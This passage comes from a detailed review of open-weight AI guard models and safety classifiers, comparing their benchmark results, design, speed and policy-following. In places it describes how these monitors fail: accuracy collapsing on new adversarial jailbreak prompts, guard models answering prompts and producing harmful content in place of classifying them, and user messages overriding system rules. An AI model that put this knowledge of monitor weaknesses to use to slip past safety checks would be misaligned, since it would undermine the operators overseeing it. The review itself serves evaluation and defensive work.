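The Qwen team's headline average is 90.0, which is higher than either figure in the last row because it uses the better mode for each test set. With the same mode throughout, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which averaged 87.0 with a single score on each set. An operator who knows that a policy is permissive can reasonably choose loose mode in advance, but nobody can choose a mode for live traffic after seeing the scores.

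The better mode is also hard to predict, since it differs even between multilingual tests. On RTP-LX, strict mode scored 92.1 in English and loose mode 74.8, and the gap was wider in several other languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model that reasons about its verdicts, includes a different multilingual test on which loose mode scored 87.1 and strict mode 78.9.

Still, the third label helps. The 4-billion-weight version scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode with the label, and 71.1 when trained without it. Moving the threshold of an ordinary two-label model might achieve some of the same gain.

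The Qwen team also released a streaming version that labels an answer after every token. The software can then stop a harmful answer partway through, with a modest loss of accuracy.

### One pass instead of token by token

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard generate their verdicts one token at a time, as a chatbot writes a reply. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLiGuard* that this is wasteful when the task is only to choose between labels. Their model, from Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion weights, while the models they compare it with have 7 to 27 billion.

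GLiGuard is an encoder, a type of model that processes a whole text at once instead of continuing it. Its input is a list of the possible labels, each with a marker in front, followed by the text to check. Every token can draw on every other, so after one pass the numbers at each marker reflect both the label and the text. A small network turns those numbers into a score for the label. GLiGuard picks whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" has the higher score, and assigns each of the 14 harm categories that has a probability of at least 0.5. The default rule marks an item unsafe if the safety label is "unsafe" or any harm category applies.

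The speed tests ran on a single NVIDIA A100 chip:

| | GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | ShieldGemma (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for 64 tokens | 26 ms | 426 ms | 85 ms |
| Delay for 1,024 tokens | 73 ms | 486 ms | 314 ms |
| Items per second, in batches of four | 133 | 8.2 | 17.2 |
| Average F1 on prompts | 87.7 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| Average F1 on responses | 82.7 | 84.1 | 66.5 |

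Model size explains only part of the gap in speed. Google's ShieldGemma is the largest model in the table but takes a fifth of Qwen3Guard's time on short inputs, because it answers with a single "Yes" or "No". An operator who needs only a verdict could probably save much of Llama Guard's time as well by stopping it after its first token. The speed figures for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard look wrong. It stayed at about 2.3 items per second at every batch size, while the model twice its size reached 19, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

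The accuracy figures make GLiGuard look somewhat better than it is. Its average on responses depends heavily on one test set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and the next best model scored 70.5. Without that set, GLiGuard averages 82.1, behind Qwen3Guard at 88.6 and WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 88.5. Zaratiana and colleagues probably copied the rival models' scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, since the numbers are identical. Any difference in how the two teams scored answers would distort the comparison. The GLiGuard team used only Qwen3Guard's strict scores. It also chose its rule for combining labels because that rule had the best average on the same prompt sets used for the reported results.

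Even with these caveats, GLiGuard performs well for its size. Its main weakness is that it flags harmless text that resembles harmful text. On XSTest, a test set designed to trigger this error, it scored 74.3 on responses, compared with 92.1 for Qwen3Guard.

The labels are part of GLiGuard's input, so a longer list makes every check slower. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents another family of encoders, describes how to avoid this by encoding the labels separately and reusing the stored results. This would suit a service where each customer has its own long policy.

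### Independent comparisons

Developers choose the test sets and settings for their own tables, so comparisons by outsiders should carry more weight. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of jailbreak defences, propose three criteria for them:

- Security: the share of attacks that the guardrail passes as safe, and the share that succeed against the whole system.
- Efficiency: the added delay and the added peak use of graphics memory.
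- Utility: the false positive rate on harmless requests.

Most comparisons of guard models cover only part of this, and usually test the guard model with no chatbot behind it.

GuardBench, from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 data sets, including more than 30,000 English prompts, 33,000 English conversations, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Its leaderboard ranks models by F1 alone. In October 2025, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B was first with an average F1 of 86.4. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 78.3 and ShieldGemma 9B scored 70.9. Qwen3Guard was not listed.

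IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* attributes the result largely to the quality of the training data, which included labels from people of varied backgrounds and examples from attacks on IBM's own models. Granite Guardian was trained only on English, yet version 3.1 8B scored between 84.8 and 86.4 in the other four languages and 90.1 on English prompts. IBM also made a 5-billion-weight version by cutting redundant layers from an 8-billion-weight one, and reports that it runs 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. On GuardBench, the smaller model scored 84.8, which is 0.7 to 1.6 points below the two larger ones.

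Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 14 models on 79,331 English samples. They ranked the models by recall, on the grounds that missing harm is worse than a false alarm. The last column here follows from their recall and precision figures:

| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
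|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |

Recall alone is a poor basis for a ranking, because a program that flagged everything would come first. Such a program would also beat eight of the 14 models on F1, since 54.7% of the samples count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard ranked first but wrongly flagged almost half of the safe samples. Its rank also depends on the researchers' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall falls to 46.8% and it drops to tenth place, but its precision rises to 89.1%, the highest of any model in the test. Harsh and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's size and its recall.

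*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* comes closest to the three criteria. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, several of whose models were tested. The company says it did the analysis independently, and it published the full text of its classifier prompts. The test covers 7,232 prompts from ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest, with separate results for the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed. Artificial Analysis also timed each model on 450 of the prompts, sent one at a time.

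Its headline average F1 gives the three sets equal weight, so one of XSTest's 450 prompts has roughly as much influence as 11 of ToxicChat's 5,083. F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are toxic, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. ToxicChat's share is much closer to that of real traffic. The separate F1 scores are therefore more useful to an operator than the average.

Other benchmarks focus on particular industries. *PolyGuard*, a data set that shares its name with the PolyGuard-Qwen model, covers eight fields, including finance and law. The 19 guard models tested on it scored unevenly across types of risk.

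### Public prompts and new ones

Most of these tests use prompts that anyone can download, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 were public and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B at 81.0%. But Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop of any model.

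Part of the fall in Young's figures comes from the mix of prompts. The totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set. The last two columns give separate estimates for the harmful prompts, calculated from Young's totals. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

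| Model | Correct, public | Correct, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard missed nearly four in five harmful prompts, whether public or new, so its apparent drop of 26 points mostly disappears. The three leading models did perform worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, for example, caught about nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones.

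One explanation is that the leading models had already trained on the public prompts, or on many like them. Their scores would then partly measure how well they recognise familiar text, and would overstate how well they handle unpublished requests. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder by design, since they came from the study itself and used styles that seemed likely to succeed. There were only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt that Young prints asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which many policies would allow.

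If difficulty explains the whole gap, the public scores are still fair for plainly harmful requests, but if training overlap explains much of it, they are too high even for those. In either case, 91% is a poor prediction of how well Qwen3Guard will do against people trying something new.

A small gap does not seem to be enough reason to prefer a model where new attacks are likely. Young suggests that it may be, and names Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But that model handled only about half of the harmful prompts correctly in both sets, and only 66% of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of its responses, it apparently answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content it should have blocked. Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6%. These rates are approximate because Young found the cases with an automatic search for long, conversational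 replies and checked only a sample by hand.

### Why the rankings disagree

Llama Guard beats ShieldGemma on GuardBench and loses to it in the other two tests:

| Model family | GuardBench, English prompts (F1) | Harsh and colleagues (recall) | Young (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 90.1 (3.1 8B) | 68.8% (8B) | 81.0% (3.3 8B) |
| Llama Guard | 82.5 (3 8B) | 33.3% (4 12B) | 48.4% (3 8B) |
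| ShieldGemma | 77.2 (2B) | 45.5% (2B) | 62.4% (2B) |
| Qwen3Guard | not listed | 84.0% (4B) | 85.3% (8B) |

The columns use different measures and sometimes different versions, so only the order within a column is very informative. Even so, much of the disagreement probably comes from the tests.

One reason guard models score differently on the same test is that they define harm differently. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreak attempts, which applies even if the underlying request is mild. Llama Guard's original six categories include no such category. About three quarters of the harmful prompts in Young's test came from collections of jailbreaks, so the test fits Qwen3Guard's policy much better than Llama Guard's. A low score for Llama Guard on this test may mean that it missed harm, or that it correctly applied a definition of harm that differs from the test's.

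The quality of the labels matters at least as much. About 85% of the samples used by Harsh and colleagues, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, and nobody labelled these by hand. The researchers counted a sample as unsafe if its toxicity score from Perspective was above 0.5, and 79% of the "safe" samples scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Most of the false alarms in the test may therefore concern text that scored just below another classifier's threshold. A model that wrongly flags 46% of such text would presumably flag a much smaller share of ordinary conversation. The test also gives very little weight to plainly harmful requests. The 154 samples from StrongREJECT made up 0.2% of the total. Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of them, while Nemotron and WildGuard caught them all.

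Changing the thresholds can change how models rank, even if the models themselves stay the same. In the same test, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma had low recall and high precision, the pattern a high threshold produces. Comparing all models at one false positive rate would remove this effect, but these rankings use each model's default verdicts.

Training data can also give a model an advantage on a benchmark even when no test prompts have leaked into it. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training set and included WildGuard's test set among their benchmarks. The two sets contain different examples but reflect the same idea of what is harmful.

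Scores also depend on set-up details that few leaderboard readers would think of. Young ran five of the models with seven different prompt templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, enough to move it several places in the ranking. Researchers also have to decide how to score responses with no readable verdict. Harsh and colleagues left them out, while Young appears to have counted them as mistakes, since Granite Guardian 3.2 5B explicitly allowed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts but got just 49.9% right.

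An operator can avoid most of these problems by labelling a few thousand items from its own traffic under its own policy and testing the candidate models on them. It should know what share of the items is harmful and report the false positive rate separately.

### What open weights show

Outside researchers could find these problems because they could run the models themselves. Young left out commercial services such as OpenAI's because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Downloaded weights also don't change, so a researcher can repeat a test on them years later, which was impossible with Perspective after Jigsaw retrained it.

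With the weights, a researcher can also test what triggered a particular verdict. If Llama Guard flags a message under O3, deleting that category from the template should change the verdict to "safe", and the score shows how close the decision was. Changing one word at a time can reveal which words matter. These tests provide useful evidence, but they are slow, and a person whose question was blocked is unlikely to run them.

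The same approach can test whether a model follows its published policy. Qwen3Guard has a category called "politically sensitive topics", which its policy defines as deliberately spreading demonstrably false information about governments, historical events or public figures. On the Qwen team's in-house set of Chinese political prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, compared with 18.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 17.8 for WildGuard. The gap may exist because the other models miss many political falsehoods, or because the in-house labels cover more than the written definition. Anyone with the weights could investigate by giving Qwen3Guard true statements about sensitive events and counting how many it flags.

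As with Perspective, outsiders would need the training examples and labelling instructions to learn why the model flags some messages and allows others. A code such as O3 identifies the topic of a violation, but not which part of the message broke the rule or why a similar message passed.

Publishing a guard model also reveals little about how a particular service uses it. The operator chooses the version, the category list and the threshold, and can keep all of them private. A user blocked by a service that runs Qwen3Guard can download the same weights and still not know whether the service uses strict or loose mode, which determines whether a borderline question is blocked.

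## gpt-oss-safeguard and policies read at run time

In July 2024, the team building GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, needed a check on the chatbot's answers. Red-teaming had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the chatbot's instructions. The team published its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), which compares three options:

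| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slow, costly and likely to hit usage limits |
| One call with all the rules in a single prompt | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and a complex prompt may fail |
| A model fine-tuned on examples | Accurate and tailored | Needs a large training set and retraining |

The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, after each answer. It reported good accuracy in testing but gave no figures, and it had a deadline for a live pilot. Users would learn that an answer had triggered a guardrail, but not which rule. The team put off deciding how to rank the rules, and accepted that some bad answers would get through because the pilot was closed to the public. It also gave up on fine-tuning, so it never found out whether a trained model would have been more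 accurate.

### One message, two policies

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, trained to apply whatever policy they are given. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to learn it from labelled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the text to be judged as input with every request, so one copy of the model can serve many customers with different rules without retraining.

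Suppose that a games company runs a public forum and a private one for its security testers. Someone posts: "The wallhack still works after yesterday's patch. It reads enemy positions from memory." The company's software sends the post to the model twice, each time with a different policy:

| | Public forum | Testers' forum |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Posts must not reveal that a cheat currently works | Posts may describe working cheats but must not link to downloads |
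| What matters in the post | It reports a working cheat | It contains no link |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

The model first writes out its reasoning in a separate channel, then gives the verdict in whatever format the policy specifies.

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a policy should contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It should avoid words like "generally" and state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, a question the GOV.UK team had put off. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best.

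Many developers find it hard to write such a policy, so OpenAI has published ready-made ones for products used by teenagers, which it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). One of them prohibits encouraging dangerous viral challenges but allows news reports that don't give enough detail to copy the challenges. An operator that uses such a policy can show the public the exact text the model receives. That was not possible with Perspective, whose published definition differed from the instructions its annotators followed. Publishing the text doesn't guarantee that the model applies it correctly, though.

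### How OpenAI limits the cost

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a model that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute.

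To keep costs down, OpenAI uses small classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to pick out relevant messages, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. OpenAI sets these classifiers to catch as much relevant material as possible, since Safety Reasoner never receives what they miss. OpenAI has not said how much this saves, but Anthropic has published measured savings for a cascade of its own.

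OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait. If Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe, OpenAI can still intervene, but the user may already have read the answer. For images and Sora 2 videos, Safety Reasoner runs during generation and can block the output before it is finished.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, with gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time) and with the ordinary gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them:

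| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column looks worse than it is. The model receives several policies together, and an item counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly under every one of them. With ten independent policies and 93% accuracy on each, the share of items with no mistakes would be

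0.93^10 ≈ 0.48.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so ten is only an illustration. A score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five, and about 96% if there were twenty. Even 93% might not be very good. If every item violated exactly one of ten policies, a program that never flagged anything would get 90% of the individual judgments right.

The clearest result is the gain of 12 to 14 points over the ordinary gpt-oss models, which suggests that the extra training helped. The smaller model leads gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

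The differences on the two public sets are much smaller. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its loose mode, did about as well as gpt-oss-safeguard on both, so reading a policy seems to offer little advantage for familiar kinds of harm. The comparison is rough because OpenAI applied its own policies to the first set and a short handwritten prompt to the second.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and compute to run on all of a large platform's content. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. Other researchers have separately tested whether the reasoning matches the verdict.

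OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could make the models say something that the system message, which ranks above it, had forbidden. The larger safeguard model passed 73% of these tests and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss models. OpenAI considers this less important for models that users aren't supposed to chat with, but it may matter more than OpenAI suggests. When gpt-oss-safeguard works as a guardrail, the arrangement is much the same, with the policy in the system message and the text being checked in the user message. The tests used a chat setting, so they don't show how often a text could change a verdict. An operator would be wise to measure this before relying on the model.

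### One call or several

The GOV.UK team was right to worry about complex prompts. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tested gpt-oss-safeguard and other models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that apply independently. The next have about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The hardest have about 33 and use invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

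The researchers ran the test in two ways. In one, the model read the whole policy and listed every violated rule. In the other, it judged one rule at a time, and the researchers combined its answers. These are the shares of cases in which the final list was exactly right:

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
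| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rule by rule | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

On policies with exceptions and conditions, the larger safeguard model almost never got the full list right in one call, but did so in 42% of cases with about 29 calls. Someone also had to work out in advance which exceptions and conditions applied to each rule, which is part of the difficulty of applying a long policy. OpenAI's user guide reports only "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy from adding policies, which seems too mild for policies like these.

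The test is harsher than most real uses. The policies are longer than OpenAI recommends, and an operator that only wants to know whether to block a message doesn't need a complete list of violations. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers more than 90% of the time, but small errors add up when every rule has to match. If 2% of the rule labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would get the full list right for only about 56% of the 29-rule policies. Label errors can't explain a score of 2%, but they do mean the best models are closer to the achievable maximum than they appear in the table.

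### DynaGuard

A few weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presented a family of smaller models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, that also read the policy at run time. The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, was interested in business rules as well as harm. One of its examples is an error that no standard list of harms covers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly offered customers refunds, and a tribunal held the airline responsible.

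The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as a ban on giving discounts, and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had models generate conversations that followed or broke them. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules more reliably. On a sample of 743 harder examples, human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

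DynaGuard can reason before its verdict or give the verdict immediately. On DynaBench, a separate test set of 543 conversations, the largest version had an F1 of 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1. A more detailed experiment with a 4-billion-weight model shows where the gain came from:

| Training | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on WildGuard's test set |
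|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| 40,000 examples with labels only | 75.9 | 53.2 |
| Labels and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 68.0 |

On DynaBench, labelled examples accounted for the whole improvement. Reasoning seems to have helped only with WildGuard's more traditional harms, which this training data didn't cover, and the reinforcement learning may explain part of that gain.

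Explanations can also help the model being guarded. When a chatbot retried its answers using DynaGuard's explanations of what was wrong with them, its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guard models produced no improvement.

DynaGuard may not closely follow the policy it receives. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that violated a policy, removed only the violated rules from the policy and ran the check again. The verdict should then change to "safe", but with DynaGuard-8B it did in only 36% of cases. The rate was 64% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, and 82% for the same model with reasoning. Part of the gap may arise because Qwen3-4B misses many violations anyway, and a model that calls most conversations safe will score well on this test. A second experiment, which avoids that problem, put the rules in a different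 order. This should make no difference, but it lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival model, but both tests are simple enough for any operator to repeat with its own policy.

### Reasoning only when it helps

Later, in *AdaGuard*, Capital One researchers Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model based on Google's Gemma 4 to reason only when it predicts that a judgment will be hard. The model judges a text under each policy separately and makes a new prediction for each one. During training, the researchers compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. They rewarded it most when reasoning had corrected a mistake and penalized it most when reasoning had spoiled a correct answer.

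The team tested AdaGuard on five public safety sets and on a set of policies from categories held out of its training:

| Model | F1, held-out policies | Average F1, all six sets | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 83.3 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning | 79.4 | 83.9 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6 | 90.0 | 22.1 |
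| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 82.0 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 89.3 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 88.2 | 90.3 | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 | 89.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B, not trained as a guardrail | 88.8 | 90.3 | 3.9 |

Selective reasoning cut AdaGuard's delay by about a third with no loss of accuracy. Turning reasoning off cut the delay by more than three quarters and lowered F1 by only about a point. Near the end of training, when AdaGuard chose to reason, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and made a correct one wrong about 17% of the time.

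At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took about a minute per item, and its average F1 fell by more than eight points. Some of the very long answers ended without a usable verdict, which may have contributed to the drop. Operators therefore can't assume that the highest setting is the most accurate.

The held-out set is a weaker test of reading policies than it appears. WildGuard, which has fixed categories, scored 77.5 on it, about two points below DynaGuard, but scored 20.9 on DynaBench in the DynaGuard team's tests. WildGuard probably did well on the held-out set because Kazemi Rad and colleagues derived their policies from existing safety data sets, so a model can often guess the verdict from general ideas of harm. They also used models from the Gemma and gpt-oss families to write and check the reasoning and verdicts in their data, which may favour related models over DynaGuard.

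Li and colleagues speed up their model in a different way, by replacing most of the written reasoning with about ten internal steps that produce no text. The model then names the violated rules. It runs about 11 times as fast as a Qwen model that reasons in text. An auditor can still see which rule the model applied but can no longer read how it reached the verdict.

### Written policies and labelled data

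OpenAI recommends a model that reads a written policy when a harm is new or changing, when the judgment is too subtle for a small classifier, when there are few labelled examples, or when good explanations matter more than speed. A trained classifier suits a stable rule and heavy traffic. The two approaches overlap, because models that read policies also learn to do so from labelled examples and do best on policies resembling those examples.

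A second, unrelated AdaGuard illustrates this. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained it to judge records of what an agent did, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. These are the accuracies on the team's own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
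| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

Each specialised model beat the other on its own developers' test. GPT-5.2, which wasn't specially trained as a guardrail, did fairly well on both. Qwen3Guard also received the policies, but it kept applying its own categories and so caught only 2% of the violations in DynaBench. Including a policy in the prompt therefore helps little if the model hasn't learned to follow it.

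The type of example also matters. Feng and colleagues included pairs in which the agent's actions stay the same and only the policy changes, so the model can't succeed by ignoring the policy. In one pair, an agent sends a document, which one policy permits and the other prohibits. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses similar pairs to train a model that checks images as well as text. When the rules changed at run time, the model's accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model of similar design.

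An operator also needs labels to find out how well a written policy works. The operator can change the policy in minutes, but won't know the new error rates until people have judged some items under the new wording. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before launch to find definitions that are too broad. This shows what the model would flag, and people must then decide which flags are right. If the policy later stops changing, the operator can use those decisions to start training a cheaper classifier.

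## Explanations on demand, and whether they match the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, so a guard model that explains every verdict is slower than one that gives only the verdict. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) measured the difference with a guard model called ARBITER. Before its verdict, ARBITER writes a short case for calling the prompt safe, a short case for calling it unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It averaged 0.664 seconds per prompt on 500 prompts, about ten times as long as a comparable model that didn't reason.

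In a later paper, the same researchers give ARBITER's average time as 0.664 seconds when the chip handles 50 prompts together. A single user would wait much longer, since ARBITER took 9.8 seconds with one prompt at a time, even though its training examples contained at most 88 tokens of reasoning. Islam and colleagues also cite an NVIDIA study in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to the delay, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 35%.

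In return, ARBITER was slightly more accurate than the model without reasoning, beating it in eight of nine tests, with an average gain of 1.5 points of F1 across all nine. That gain may not come from the reasoning, because ARBITER's training also gives the few tokens of the verdict more weight than the long passages before it. With ordinary training, in which every token counts equally, the same reasoning lowered F1 in eight of the nine tests. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the special weighting but without reasoning, so it can't separate the two effects.

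If written reasons add so little accuracy, they are mainly useful to the people who read them, and nobody reads the reasons for most verdicts. Three systems therefore leave out most or all of the explanation unless someone needs it.

### Three ways to write less

*YuFeng-XGuard* describes a model from Alibaba that gives its verdict before any explanation. The model receives a list of 29 short codes, one for safe text and 28 for kinds of harm, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons. The first token of its answer is the code it chooses, and this token also provides a confidence score, as with Llama Guard. The software can stop the model there or, if an auditor wants a reason, let it continue and explain the chosen code.

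The 8-billion-weight version had an average F1 of 82.8 on ten sets of prompts and 85.7 on seven sets of responses. A 0.6-billion-weight version came close, at 82.5 and 84.8. Without two of the ten prompt sets, PolyGuard-7B would be slightly ahead of the larger version on prompts. One of those two sets, S-Eval, also supplied YuFeng-XGuard's categories and some of its training data. The team doesn't report the delay in milliseconds, but another model of the same size, described below, needs about 70 milliseconds for a one-word choice, so YuFeng-XGuard's first token should take roughly as long on similar hardware.

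The Alibaba team also tried having the model explain before choosing the code. This lowered F1 in all eight groups of tests, by up to 2.3 points. After further training that rewarded correct verdicts, explaining first helped in six of the eight groups. The largest gain was on multilingual prompts, where F1 rose from 76.5 to 79.3. The team left this extra training out of the released model because it did little for the fast mode.

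LPG, the model from Li and colleagues, reasons in about ten internal steps. At each step, it applies a small transformation to its internal state, a long list of numbers, and uses the result as its next input. An ordinary language model instead turns its state into a token and takes that token as its next input. LPG uses four steps to work out what the user wants and six to work out which of the supplied rules apply, then writes a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

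To get useful information into those steps, Li and colleagues had a larger model write an analysis of each training example. They trained LPG to match the internal states associated with that analysis, and to keep enough information in its ten steps to reconstruct a summary of the analysis. After training, they discarded the component that reconstructed the summaries, so LPG can't produce summaries when it is used.

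These are the averages over two tests with supplied policies, with one item at a time on an A100 chip:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG, 4 billion weights | 84.5% | 77.9 | 748 ms |
| DynaGuard-8B | 76.7% | 68.2 | 1,296 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text | 71.1% | 64.6 | 8,383 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 60.4% | 25.1 | 4,021 ms |

GuardReasoner is an earlier guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. It does badly here partly because its training covered general categories of harm, not policies that change with each request.

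LPG's average combines two very different scores. It scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, after training on other examples from the same collection, but 72.2% on a modified version of DynaBench, where DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. The modified version shuffles some of the policies and removes the violated rule from others, to check whether a model follows the policy it receives. This test matters most for LPG's main claim, and LPG's lead shrinks to 0.4 percentage points on it. Both of LPG's scores count only the verdict, not whether it named the right rule.

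Without any internal steps, LPG scored 68.1% on the modified DynaBench. The ten steps raised this to 72.2%, and full written reasoning raised it to 73.1% but took almost five times as long. The internal steps therefore provided most of the benefit of written reasoning without producing the text.

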